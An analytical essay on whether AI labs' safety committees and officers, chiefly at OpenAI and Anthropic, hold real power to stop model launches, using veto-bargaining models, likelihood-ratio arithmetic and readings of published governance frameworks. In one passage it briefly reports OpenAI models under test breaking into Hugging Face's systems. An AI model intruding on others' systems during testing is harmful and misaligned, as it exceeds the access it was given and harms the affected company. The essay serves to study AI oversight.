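# Judging whether unused safety vetoes at AI labs carry real authority

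## What an unused veto can mean

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a small panel of board members, has authority to delay the release of a new AI model. Its chair, Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee can "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met" (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel may have one of the most important roles…*). He declined to say whether it had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential.

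A week before the interview, the attorneys general of California and Delaware had made Kolter's oversight a key part of the agreements that let OpenAI adopt a new business structure and raise capital more easily. The two states were therefore relying on a power without giving the public a way to check whether it was used. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy nonprofit Encode, told O'Brien that the commitments could matter a great deal if board members took them seriously, or could be "words on paper", and he thought nobody yet knew which.

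The same doubt applies to any AI company that gives a committee, an officer or a board a veto, meaning the power to stop or delay a training run, an internal use or a release that others want. If no outsider has ever seen the veto used, it may work so well that bad proposals never reach it, or it may be one that the company's leaders would ignore.

### What a frontier lab decides, and who judges safety

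A frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable AI models, has to decide whether to train a model, whether to let its own staff use it, and whether to release it to customers. It can make each decision separately. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) recounts that with its model Astra, in the summer of 2026, the company paused some training for two weeks, kept certain larger runs on hold for longer, and delayed the release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the same model also mentions a "blocking" evaluation before internal use, a test of whether the model behaves as its developers intend. A committee that controls releases may have no say over what researchers train or run internally, where a model can do harm before any customer uses it.

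Several layers of people judge whether a model is safe enough. Staff researchers test it for dangerous abilities, such as finding unknown security flaws or helping someone make a biological weapon, and compare the results with thresholds in a written policy, which OpenAI calls its Preparedness Framework. In August 2026, the researchers leading that work on cybersecurity, on biological and chemical risks, and on AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety, according to a company spokesperson quoted in TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). OpenAI disputes the article's headline claim. Kolter's committee sits above the staff. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) says that company leadership briefs the committee on the test results for major releases. The staff and the committee together make up the lab's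 safety function, while "leadership" means the chief executive and the other executives who run the business.

### Formal and real authority

The economics paper *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) defines formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. Different people often hold the two. For example, shareholders have limited control over a board of directors, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp their divisions' proposals.

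In their account the gap comes from information. A superior holds the right to decide, and a subordinate proposes projects. The subordinate learns what the possible projects are worth with probability $e$ and then proposes a personal favourite. The superior, who has many other things to look into, learns the same with probability $E$. In the simplest version of the model both of them prefer the same project with probability $\alpha$. The superior overrules the subordinate only when she is informed and her favourite differs. An uninformed superior accepts the proposal, because anything she chose for herself would probably be worse. It follows that an overruling occurs with probability

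$$e \times E \times (1-\alpha).$$

Now let a safety committee be the superior and management the subordinate, and assume that management always knows which project it wants ($e = 1$). Suppose one committee properly examines 10% of proposals and would reject 20% if it understood them all. It overrules management in 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%, of cases. Another committee properly examines 90% and would reject only 2%, so it overrules management in 0.9 × 0.02, or 1.8%, of cases. Over ten releases, each has more than an 80% chance of never overruling management, so an outsider who counts vetoes cannot tell them apart. Yet the first committee approves 90% of the proposals it would reject if it understood them.

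In Aghion and Tirole's model, an informed superior who says no gets her way. That can't be assumed at an AI lab, where a committee might understand an AI system well and object to its launch, and the chief executive might launch it anyway. Real authority therefore needs a stricter definition here: the power to make a decision stick when leadership wants the opposite. A committee needs knowledge to use that power, since it can't object to a danger it hasn't noticed, but knowledge alone isn't enough.

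One test of any veto, used or unused, is whether it would hold in a conflict case, meaning a decision where the safety function objects and leadership wants to proceed. If the committee delays a model that the chief executive also wanted to delay, the delay doesn't show who would have prevailed in a disagreement. Neither does a launch that everyone approved. Many labs have had no conflict case, or none in public, so the evidence about their vetoes has to be indirect.

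### Six explanations for a record without vetoes

An unused veto may be a deterrent veto, which goes unused because people avoid submitting proposals they expect to be blocked. Suppose a research team knows that a model will go no further if it fails the test OpenAI requires before internal use. The team keeps working on the model until it expects a pass, and only then submits it. The log would contain only passes, even though the test had changed every model on it. Deterrence is hard to establish, because the team might have done the same work out of caution or fear of lawsuits.

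The veto may instead be empty, meaning that in a real conflict leadership would overrule it or go around it, or that its holder would never try to use it. A committee might receive the test results two days before a launch the company has already announced. If it objected, the executives would tell it that the date is fixed. More likely, its members would expect that answer and say nothing, so the minutes would record no dispute. The late briefing and the deadline are enough to make the veto empty, even if no one acts in bad faith. Aghion and Tirole give a similar everyday example of directors who get involved only once the annual report reaches them and usually have to rubber-stamp it.

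A veto may also go unused because the people who hold it want what leadership wants. The committee that OpenAI first announced in May 2024 included the chief executive, Sam Altman, and its job was to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). A panel that includes the chief executive will seldom object to the chief executive's plans. Altman left the committee later in 2024, which observers saw as making it more independent, according to O'Brien. Agreement is not necessarily a bad sign, since leadership may be as cautious as any safety officer would want. But it leaves the committee's real authority untested, and it could end with a new chief executive or a harder commercial year. The committee's membership offers some evidence of how closely its views match leadership's. The researcher Paul Christiano joined in September 2026, and in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*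 he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level (Christiano, 2026). A member who says this publicly is less likely to share all of leadership's preferences, but he is only one member of the committee.

A veto may go unused because no proposal has yet been bad enough to refuse. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "Critical" level for the most dangerous capabilities, and Astra, in September 2026, was the first model the company placed there. Someone who held a veto only over Critical models would have had nothing to refuse until then. Aghion and Tirole add that a superior may build a reputation for leaving small matters alone and intervening only in important ones, so a long period without intervention need not be a sign of weakness. There are two reasons to be wary of this explanation in OpenAI's case. First,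 Kolter told O'Brien that the committee's concerns ran well beyond catastrophe to "the entire swath of safety and security issues", including users' mental health, and the company was by then facing a wrongful-death lawsuit over a teenager's long conversations with ChatGPT. A committee with so broad a remit should have occasion to object more often. Second, OpenAI itself judges whether a model has reached the Critical threshold. After OpenAI models under test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the founder of a watchdog group told Fortune (2026) that on a plain reading those models already met the Critical standard. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about this.

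A committee can also impose a partial stop, such as a delay, a condition, a restriction or a required change. Kolter himself described the power as a delay until certain mitigations are in place. A committee could use it at every launch and still truthfully report that it had never blocked a model. Outsiders see delays, but they rarely see who caused them. Before GPT-5 came out, OpenAI delayed the release of an open-weight model, one that anybody could download and run, for safety reasons. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety* reported the news as Altman's own announcement. That announcement is consistent with a delay that the committee insisted on, one that a research team asked for, or one that Altman wanted from the start.

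Finally, the safety function may have used its veto in secret. Labs have commercial reasons not to reveal that they built something they were afraid to sell, and outsiders cannot see a refusal made before any product announcement, such as a ban on staff using a model never named in public. Even a planned release can be cancelled without public notice. OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Kolter's appeal to confidentiality is consistent with his committee having made several refusals or none.

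At a large lab, several of these explanations probably hold at once. In a single launch, engineers might drop a risky feature because they expect the committee to object, the committee might ask for better monitoring before it agrees to the rest, and both might be recorded only in confidential minutes. The explanations can also vary from one decision to the next. A committee might have real authority over releases, which regulators and journalists watch, but no real authority over training runs, which they can't see.

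A veto can be empty, because leadership would override it when it mattered, and still deter proposers who believe it is real. A product manager who thinks the committee can block a launch will prepare carefully for it, even if the chief executive has privately decided never to let the committee block anything important. Such a veto improves many ordinary proposals but fails on the one that leadership cares about most. Proof that staff change their plans to satisfy a safety committee therefore does not show that the committee would win a conflict case. Such proof counts for more when the executives themselves changed their plans.

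### How much silence should count

Christiano wrote on joining the committee that the rest of the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". When a veto goes unused, outsiders can verify only that nobody used it, which fits all six explanations. But non-use is more likely under some explanations than others, and that difference can help outsiders judge between them.

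The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing a piece of evidence if the veto is real, divided by the probability of seeing it if the veto is empty. A ratio above 1 favours a real veto, and a ratio below 1 favours an empty one. Evidence with a ratio of 1 should not change anyone's mind, however striking it looks.

Suppose a lab has released ten models and no veto has become public. Suppose also that a lab with a real veto would have this record 60% of the time, because deterrence, agreement and secrecy can each explain the lack of a public veto. A lab with an empty veto would have it 95% of the time; the other 5% covers cases where leadership stops a model for its own reasons and credits the committee. The likelihood ratio is 0.60 / 0.95, or about 0.63, which makes the record moderate evidence against a real veto. Someone who started at even odds would multiply them by this ratio and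 now hold odds of 0.63 to 1 that the veto is real, a probability of about 39%.

The percentages are illustrative, and changing them changes the answer. If the lab keeps nearly everything confidential, a real veto might leave a clean public record 90% of the time. The ratio then rises to about 0.95 and the final probability to 49%, close to the starting probability. Secrecy removes the information the record would otherwise give about the veto, without making the veto look better or worse.

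Kolter's refusal to answer is also weak evidence about the committee's authority. A chair bound by confidentiality would decline to answer regardless of whether the committee had stopped five models or none, and whether or not leadership respected it, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The refusal therefore gives little support to readers who took it as a sign of weakness, or to those who took it as discretion about disputes the committee had won.

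The public record had no example of a leading lab holding a model back until 2026, when OpenAI slowed Astra in August and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra the following month. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described the August delay as possibly the first public example of a frontier lab slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. It is still unclear who has the power to hold a model back. TNW observed in August that OpenAI had not said who decided to slow Astra, and the company's own account in *Path to Astra* uses only "we". If the executives wanted the delay themselves, it was not a conflict case, because no objection had to hold against them.

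## How often a working veto should be used

A record without vetoes counts against a safety committee only if a committee with real authority would probably have refused something by now. Political scientists have studied the same problem in governments, where presidents, courts and voters can reject what others propose. Their basic result is that even a powerful veto goes unused when everyone knows exactly what its holder will refuse. Vetoes occur when people have to guess, and AI labs have to guess a great deal because they learn what a model can do only by testing it.

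### Power that works through expectation

In 1937 the political scientist Carl Friedrich formulated a "rule of anticipated reactions", which holds that people often adjust their conduct to the response they expect from someone else. This kind of influence leaves almost no outward sign. Friedrich gave the example of Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior British Foreign Office official who, when asked how far public opinion affected foreign policy, could name only one case in which it had forced a change. Friedrich thought the answer misleading, because officials considered almost daily how Parliament and the public would react to their next move, and they avoided reversals by guessing right. He also argued that if an observer can trace even one reversal to a group, that group has probably influenced many other decisions.

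Standard measures of power miss this. In *The Concept of Power*, Dahl defined power as a relation between people, precisely enough to rank US senators by their power over legislation. His conditions included a positive action by the power holder and a demonstrable connection to the person influenced. Nagel objected in *Some questions about the concept of power* (1968) that these conditions exclude anticipated reactions. Someone applying them to a safety committee would look for a refusal and a launch that changed because of it. If the engineers already knew the committee's standards and followed them, there would be no refusal and no changed launch, so the committee would score zero.

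Nagel later developed a theory that people comply according to how they expect the powerful person to act, whatever that person actually does. This fits Friedrich's rule, but it makes the evidence hard for outsiders to get. They would have to know what a product manager expected the committee to say, and what she would have proposed if she had expected something else.

Evidence of a veto's authority may also fade with time. Samuel and Zelditch (1986), in *Expectations, Shared Awareness, and Power*, argue that as a power relation settles, people comply more while the powerful side makes fewer demands and threats and imposes fewer penalties. They offer this as an intuition that a good theory should explain, not as a measured trend. If it holds at AI labs, a strong committee would issue most of its vetoes in its first years.

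A quiet committee is not necessarily powerful, because leadership may have wanted what the committee wanted. The political theorist Keith Dowding, whose view is discussed in *power and luck* (2012), distinguishes power from luck by asking what would happen if other people's preferences changed. An actor's luck varies with those preferences, but her power stays the same. By that standard, a committee that gets its way only under a cautious chief executive has been lucky.

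### Why a proposer who knows the limit never provokes a veto

*Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty, 2004) describes the simplest version of the theory, a game between Congress and the US president. The game has a proposer, a veto holder and a status quo. Each side has a favourite outcome on a line and likes other outcomes less the further they are from it. The proposer makes one offer, and the veto holder either accepts it or keeps the status quo.

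For an AI launch, let the line run from 0, where the model stays inside the lab, to 10, where anyone can use it without restrictions. The status quo is $q = 0$ and leadership's favourite is $c = 10$. The committee's favourite is $p = 3$, perhaps a release to a small group of vetted customers. If the model stays in the lab, the committee ends up 3 points from what it wants. It will therefore accept any launch $b$ that is no more than 3 points away on the other side:

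$$0 \le b \le 2p - q = 6.$$

Leadership can work out this limit for itself. A proposal of 10 would bring a veto and leave the model at 0, so leadership picks the best launch that the committee will accept:

$$b^* = \min(c,\ 2p - q) = \min(10,\ 6) = 6.$$

The committee approves, so the veto goes unused even though it has moved the launch from 10 to 6. No veto occurs with other numbers either. A leadership that knows the committee's limit gains nothing by exceeding it, because a veto would restore the status quo, which the leadership could have kept by proposing nothing. Cameron and McCarty conclude that, under these assumptions, one cannot infer the extent of veto power from how often vetoes occur.

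Weak vetoes leave the same record. If the committee's favourite were 6, it would accept anything up to 12, and leadership would launch at 10 as though there were no committee. Or the committee's favourite might stay at 3, but the full board, whose favourite is 6, could overrule it. Leadership would again propose 10, and the committee would have no reason to refuse a launch that the board would approve anyway. As a real example, Miller (2017) notes in *Executive Veto Power and Constitutional Design* that some European monarchs can refuse an act of parliament in principle but not in practice.

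These cases differ in the launch itself, which is at 6 in the first and at 10 in the others. An outsider sees the launch but doesn't know what leadership would have done without a committee. Someone with access to internal records could count the launches that went ahead against the safety function's stated view, which would be more useful than counting vetoes. Such launches are the equivalent of what Cameron and McCarty call a president getting "rolled", which happens when a law he opposes passes anyway. They predict that this happens less often to presidents who have a veto. The count could miss some launches that safety staff opposed, because people who expect to lose may not state their view.

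Even a real veto may provide less safety than its holder would like. A launch at 6 is exactly as far from the committee's favourite as no launch. Miller points out that the side that moves first takes almost all of the gain from a compromise. The committee would do better if it could commit itself to accepting only a launch at 3. Leadership prefers 3 to 0, so it would comply, and again there would be no veto. Written safety thresholds could serve as that commitment if leadership believed the committee would enforce them even against a launch it preferred to no launch. Miller adds that it isn't clear how a veto holder can make such a threat credible.

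### How uncertainty brings vetoes back

Miller also works through the game with proposers who don't think ahead. Such a leadership proposes 10 every time, and the committee refuses every time, though both sides would have preferred a launch at 5 to none. The committee has the same power as before, but it now has a long list of vetoes, all caused by the proposer's lack of foresight.

Real proposers fall somewhere in between, because they think ahead but don't know everything. Cameron and Gibson (2020) write in *New Directions in Veto Bargaining* that a veto in this kind of bargaining requires both disagreement and incomplete information. They compare it to a strike, a lawsuit or a war. If both sides knew how the fight would end, they could agree on that result at the start and avoid the fight.

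Cameron and McCarty show how a veto can follow from a reasonable gamble. Say that leadership doesn't know whether it faces a strict committee with a favourite of $e = 3$, which accepts launches up to 6, or a moderate one with a favourite of $m = 4$, which accepts launches up to 8. It thinks the committee is strict with probability $\pi$. A plan at 6 is safe. A plan at 8 succeeds only with a moderate committee, so on average it yields $8(1-\pi)$. Leadership does better by gambling when $8(1-\pi) > 6$, or in general when

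$$\pi < \frac{m-e}{m-q} = \frac{4-3}{4-0} = 25\%.$$

If leadership thinks there is a 10% chance that the committee is strict, it makes the risky proposal, and the committee vetoes it about one time in ten. At 30%, leadership makes the safe proposal and the committee never vetoes it. A committee with a stronger reputation for strictness can therefore issue fewer vetoes.

Vetoes also become more likely as the two sides' wishes move apart. If leadership wanted only 7, the riskier plan would gain it one point over the safe plan, so leadership would gamble only when the chance of strictness was below one in seven. By this reasoning, silence from a committee whose members have publicly disagreed with the company's direction is more informative than silence from a committee of like-minded colleagues. Paul Christiano's published doubts make OpenAI's committee slightly more like the first kind.

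Leadership also has less to lose from a refusal if it can return with a second plan. In one of Cameron and McCarty's examples, a proposer with a single chance risks a refusal when the probability of facing the strict type of veto holder is at most 50%. With a 40% chance of a second round, it takes that risk at probabilities up to 62.5%. The veto holder may then refuse an acceptable plan in the hope of a better one. Cameron and McCarty predict more vetoes of important bills than of minor ones, since an important bill is more likely to come back after a refusal. A lab's flagship model is also likely to come back. If the analogy holds, a committee with real authority over flagship models should cause delays and revised plans, and an outsider who counts only cancelled models will miss most of these.

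AI labs face a further uncertainty. Congress knows what its bill contains when it sends it to the president, but a lab may set a launch date, sign up customers and book computing capacity before it knows whether the finished model can, for example, break into a well-defended network. Leadership then has to guess both what the tests will show and how the committee will react, which the committee itself may not know in advance. Miller makes this point about presidents, who probably can't say exactly where the line is between bills they would sign and bills they would veto. A committee faced with a new kind of dangerous ability has to draw part of its line on the spot.

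### What forty launches without a veto are worth

These guesses will sometimes be wrong, and the error rate determines how much a record with no vetoes should count. The figures below are illustrative, not estimates for any lab.

Take a lab that has made 40 launches, and assume that its leadership misjudges the limit 5% of the time. A committee with a real veto refuses each of those proposals. The probability that it never has to refuse anything is

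$$0.95^{40} \approx 0.13.$$

If the veto is empty, leadership goes ahead regardless, so a record without vetoes is certain. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 0.13, meaning that such a record is about 8 times as likely if the veto is empty as if it is real. Someone who began at even odds would then give the veto about an 11% chance of being real.

If leadership's error rate is only 1%, the absence of vetoes is much weaker evidence that the committee lacks real authority. Even a committee that could stop any launch would have a probability of $0.99^{40}$, or about 0.67, of vetoing none of the 40, so the absence of vetoes favours an empty veto over a working one by only 1.5 to 1.

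Secrecy has a similar effect. If the error rate is 5% but 90% of vetoes never become public, an outsider has a 0.5% chance per launch of learning about one. The probability that a working veto produces no publicly known vetoes in 40 launches rises to $0.995^{40}$, or about 0.82, and the evidence that the veto is empty falls to about 1.2 to 1. An auditor who read the committee's minutes and found no vetoes would again have evidence of 8 to 1 from the same 40 launches.

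| Misjudged launches | Vetoes kept secret | Public vetoes to expect in 40 launches | Chance of silence if the veto is real | Silence favours an empty veto by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | 2 | 13% | 8 to 1 |
| 1% | none | 0.4 | 67% | 1.5 to 1 |
| 5% | 90% | 0.2 | 82% | 1.2 to 1 |
| 1% | 90% | 0.04 | 96% | 1.04 to 1 |

The middle column's calculation also works for other cases. The expected number of public refusals from a real veto is the number of launches multiplied by the error rate and by the share of vetoes that would become public. If that number is below about 0.5, the absence of public refusals is only weak evidence that the veto is empty. If it is three, their absence is roughly 20 times as likely with an empty veto as with a real one.

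An outsider won't know the error rate, so it is better to average over the possible rates than to pick one. If 5% and 1% seem equally likely and there is no secrecy, a real veto goes unused about 40% of the time. Non-use is therefore about 2.5 times as likely if the veto is empty as if it is real.

### When the calculation fails

The calculation treats the 40 launches as separate tests, but many of a lab's launches are variants of one model. If the first version is within the committee's limit, the cheaper and faster versions probably are too. In the extreme case, the 40 launches come from eight families of five models, and each family passes or fails as a whole. The chance that a real veto goes unused is then $0.95^8$, or 66%, and the evidence against a real veto falls from 8:1 to 1.5:1. An outsider should count only the launches where something new could have gone wrong, which may be far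 fewer than the total.

The limit and models' distance from it may also change. Early models may have been so far from any dangerous ability that nobody could have misjudged them. If the error rate was 0.1% for the first 35 launches and 5% for the last five, the absence of vetoes favours an empty veto over a working one by only 1.3 to 1, and nearly all of that comes from the last five. The committee may also loosen its standards when competitors release similar models. It would then issue no vetoes because it had come to agree with leadership, and the calculation would not show this.

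A committee can veto a misjudged launch only if it notices the problem. If its briefings reveal half of the misjudged launches, the expected veto rate drops to 2.5%, and the evidence weakens to about 2.8 to 1. This shouldn't reassure anyone who relies on the committee for safety, because the committee approved the other half.

Early consultation also makes formal vetoes rarer, but in this case their absence is a good sign. Safety staff may tell a product team in an ordinary meeting that its plan will fail, and the team may fix it before the committee sees it. If this catches four out of five errors, the veto rate at the formal vote falls from 5% to 1%, and silence again favors the view that the veto lacks authority by only 1.5 to 1. If the committee then notices only half of the remaining errors, the rate falls to 0.5% and the ratio to 1.2 to 1, without any secrecy. Earlier drafts of the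 plan may still show what the staff achieved.

A committee may also leave its veto unused because another body is stricter. *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis* (Ganghof, 2003) reviews a theory in which a veto holder whose preferences lie between those of the others is "absorbed" and makes no difference. If a lab's lawyers already refuse everything the committee would refuse, the committee never needs its veto, though the veto might hold in a conflict.

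There are so many possible adjustments that anyone who wants to defend a committee that has never used its veto can find one that fits. Ganghof warns of the same problem in political science, where a scholar who is flexible enough about what the actors wanted can almost always explain an outcome by somebody's veto. He also warns that the reasoning is circular when the only evidence of what the actors wanted is the behaviour it is supposed to explain. It would be circular in the same way to say that a committee approved every launch because every launch was safe enough, if the only evidence that they were safe enough was the committee's approval. An outsider can reduce this danger by choosing an error rate and a limit before looking at the record, using thresholds that the lab published before the launches or views that the committee's members stated before they joined.

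### Why many vetoes do not prove strength

A long list of refusals does not prove that a committee's veto carries real authority. Proposers who never think ahead produce the longest lists, and a team that keeps submitting plans it should know will fail may not take the committee seriously. A high count could equally reflect poor internal testing, which leaves the team unable to tell which plans will fail.

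A veto holder may also refuse a proposal to build a reputation for strictness. In Cameron and McCarty's account, a moderate president gains if Congress believes he is extreme, so he may veto an early bill that he prefers to the status quo. Similarly, a moderate committee that would accept launches up to 8 could refuse one at 7, in the hope that leadership will propose 6 from then on. The refusal would block the launch, but it would also make the committee look stricter than it is. If the committee did this with a minor product, its success would be little evidence of what would happen with a model the company's revenue depended on.

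Sometimes the proposer wants the veto. In a "blame-game" veto, Congress passes a bill that it knows the president will reject, because it gains more from showing voters his position than from a compromise. Cameron and Gibson give the example of a family leave bill that a Democratic Congress sent to President George H. W. Bush just before the 1992 election. Bush had publicly opposed the bill, and Congress clearly lacked the votes to override him. The Democrats used his veto as a campaign issue and passed family leave the following year, after winning the presidency.

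Political scientists disagree about how common this is. Cameron looked for prominent twentieth-century vetoes that came shortly before a presidential election and led to a hopeless override attempt, and found relatively few. A newspaper study by Gilmour, which Cameron and McCarty describe, suggests it is more common. If vetoes came from honest miscalculation, they should surprise people, but press coverage had predicted most of them.

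People at a lab could have several motives for staging a refusal. A product team that is behind schedule could submit an unready model so that the safety committee takes the blame for the delay. Executives who have already decided to drop a model could let the committee refuse it first, which would reassure regulators without changing the lab's plans. A veto holder could also object for show, expecting to be overruled. Cameron and McCarty describe work by Magar on "publicity stunts", in which a president vetoes a bill although the legislature is certain to override him. Ten such objections would show that a committee disagreed with the lab's decisions but had no real authority over them.

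A first veto can still be strong evidence, as Friedrich thought a first reversal was. With 40 launches, a 5% error rate and no secrecy, a real veto would produce at least one refusal 87% of the time. If an empty veto had a 5% chance of producing a refusal for show, seeing at least one refusal would favour a real veto by about 17 to 1, or about 4 to 1 if that chance were 20%. Further refusals add less evidence than they would if they were independent, because leaders willing to stage one refusal can stage several.

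The value of a refusal as evidence depends mostly on how likely leadership was to want it. A blame-game veto needs an audience, so a refusal that the company tried to keep quiet is less likely to be one. A single refusal that blocks a launch leadership was visibly pressing for, and that becomes public against leadership's wishes, is better evidence of real authority than a long list of refusals that the company published itself.

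## Reading the charter: who may stop what, and who may overrule

Anyone can read the published policies and agreements that set out whether a safety committee has the right to refuse a launch, though few outsiders will ever see it refuse one that leadership is pressing for. These documents establish the committee's formal authority, but they can't establish that leadership would respect it. They can also show that a committee has no formal veto. If it may only advise and the chief executive may approve a launch, the committee has no right to block it.

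Governance documents are full of words such as "oversight" and "accountability", which sound like powers and often aren't. An assessor can get past them by asking six questions of every document, in this order:

1. Which decisions does the rule cover (training, internal use or release), and who decides whether a given model falls under it at all?
2. Does the body recommend, delay or approve? A recommendation is advice, a delay runs out, and a right to approve holds the launch until the body agrees. A body that "reviews" gets information and nothing else, unless another clause adds a power.
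3. Does a launch need a yes, or only the absence of a no? If it needs a yes, a late briefing holds up the launch. If it needs only silence, a late briefing helps the launch through.
4. Who can override the body, amend the rule or dismiss the people who hold the power? Leadership needs only one of these routes.
5. What must the body see, and how long before the decision?
6. Must somebody record an override, and must the company publish it?

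A weak answer early in the list limits what the later answers are worth: a right to approve releases, however strong, doesn't reach training.

### OpenAI's advisers and its board

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies only to severe harm, on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It does not cover users' mental health, which Zico Kolter counts among his committee's concerns.

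The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of OpenAI leaders, reviews the test results and planned safeguards for each model in scope. It can recommend the launch, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient and recommend better ones or a more limited launch. OpenAI does not list outright refusal as an option, and it wants recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". If the group followed these rules exactly, its stops would be partial, and an outsider looking for outright refusals would find none.

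The group sends its recommendations to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. That person makes all final decisions, including whether to launch and whether to accept the remaining risk. Leadership may also decide without the group, and OpenAI states that the group has no power to "filibuster". Leadership appoints the members, for one-year terms, and the chair, who has the last word inside the group. When someone proposes a change to the framework, the group again recommends and leadership decides. On paper, then, the group has no veto. It has the final say only on whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear.

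The group may still have influence, because a chief executive who rejects written expert advice will have to defend that choice if something goes wrong. OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information, so they could compare the advice with what the company launched. OpenAI promises the public less information. It says it will publish its reasoning for major deployments, but it doesn't explicitly promise to disclose that leadership rejected a recommendation.

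One clause in the framework looks stronger than any committee because it takes effect without a vote. If a model reaches the Critical level, the clause calls for a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. But somebody still has to judge that the model has crossed the threshold, and later that the new safeguards are good enough. Leadership makes the final decision on both. OpenAI announced on the same day that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release.

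The board sits above leadership. Its Safety and Security Committee, which Kolter chairs, can review decisions and demand reports, but the framework gives the board, not the committee, the power to reverse a decision or mandate a different course "where necessary." The framework does not require a launch to wait for either body, so a launch goes ahead if the directors do nothing.

The bargaining model of vetoes gives a sense of what that default costs. In the earlier example, launches ran from 0 to 10, a refusal left the model at 0, and a committee whose favourite was 3 could hold leadership to a launch at 6. Now let leadership launch first. The board, whose favourite is also 3, can step in and impose 3, but doing so costs it $k$ points in lost customers, embarrassment and conflict. It will tolerate any launch within $k$ points of 3, so leadership picks

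$$b^* = \min(10,\ 3 + k).$$

When $k$ is 1, leadership goes no further than 4, and the board does better than it would with an ordinary veto because it can dictate terms as well as block. When $k$ is 5, leadership launches at 8. When $k$ is 7 or more, leadership launches at 10, as though there were no board. Directors who hear of a plan early can change it easily, but nobody can recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. The power to reverse a decision is therefore most useful when management briefs the directors well before a launch, and the framework sets no deadline for that briefing.

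Kolter described a right to request delays, which is more than the framework gives his committee. O'Brien reported that the 2025 memorandum between OpenAI and California's attorney general also lets Kolter attend all meetings of the for-profit company's board, where he has no seat, and see the information that board receives about AI safety decisions. Kolter said the agreements with the two states largely confirmed powers the committee already had. But the agreements make those powers harder to remove, because OpenAI can't change them on its own the way it can change its framework.

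OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to explain how it meets new laws in California and the EU, contains a firmer rule. If the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, "the model is not deployed" unless further safeguards reduce it enough. The rule doesn't specify who makes that judgement. Section 6, on responsibility for risk management, assigns legal compliance to two subsidiaries, one American and one Irish, and gives the Irish company's directors oversight of systemic risk for EU purposes. It mentions no power for those directors to stop a model. For details of how OpenAI governs deployment, it refers to Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework, under which the chief executive decides.

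The newer document is also easier to amend than its legal purpose suggests. OpenAI's legal department oversees changes, and the company presents material ones to Kolter's committee and the Irish board "for oversight", but neither has to approve them. OpenAI must publish the changes and its reasons within 30 days. When it introduced the document, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

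### Anthropic's officer and its policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) gives more authority to a single official. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, approves "relevant model development or deployment decisions". Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which assesses the dangers of its public models and certain internal ones. The chief executive and the officer together decide whether that assessment is adequate and what development or deployment should follow.

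Some decisions need the officer's approval, whereas OpenAI's advisory group has no approval to withhold. But the policy has no rule for when the chief executive wants to proceed and the officer refuses. The officer holds a veto if both must agree, but is only an adviser if the chief executive prevails. The policy also doesn't specify who appoints the officer or who can dismiss her. An assessor with access to Anthropic should ask about these two points first.

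The policy covers some decisions more tightly than others. Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report for every release, but it promises a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. It may also start using a powerful model internally between reports, in which case the next report has to explain how the company made that decision and whether it still looks reasonable. That explanation can embarrass people who decided badly, but it comes too late to stop the company from starting to use the model.

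Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside advisers, normally receive a Risk Report and the internal feedback on it after the chief executive and the officer have approved the report. They should therefore be able to read what staff objected to. The board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report if "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in a decision to move forward. This is the argument that a model adds little danger because competitors' models are already dangerous. A company would probably use it to justify launching something it couldn't show to be safe, so this is a sensible place for a veto.

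However, someone must first decide that the argument plays a "major role", and Anthropic doesn't say who. The officer's general duties include judgement calls on how to interpret the policy, so she could decide whether the veto applies to a report that she and the chief executive have just written. Anthropic handled a neighbouring clause better by naming who decides. That clause requires an outside review of any Risk Report that covers a highly capable model and hides important information from the public, and the officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust can each judge that the public version hides too much.

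The policy's history shows how much the power to amend it matters. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that, under the first version, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. In February 2026 the company dropped that pledge by changing the policy, so nobody had to overrule a safety officer. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that one executive argued unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

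The chief executive and the officer now propose such changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Some changes strengthened outside scrutiny, such as an April revision that let the trust demand an external review of a Risk Report and approve the choice of reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). Others narrowed staff access. All staff with ordinary clearance could previously read the fully unredacted reports, but since July the company has had to show them to at least 200 employees.

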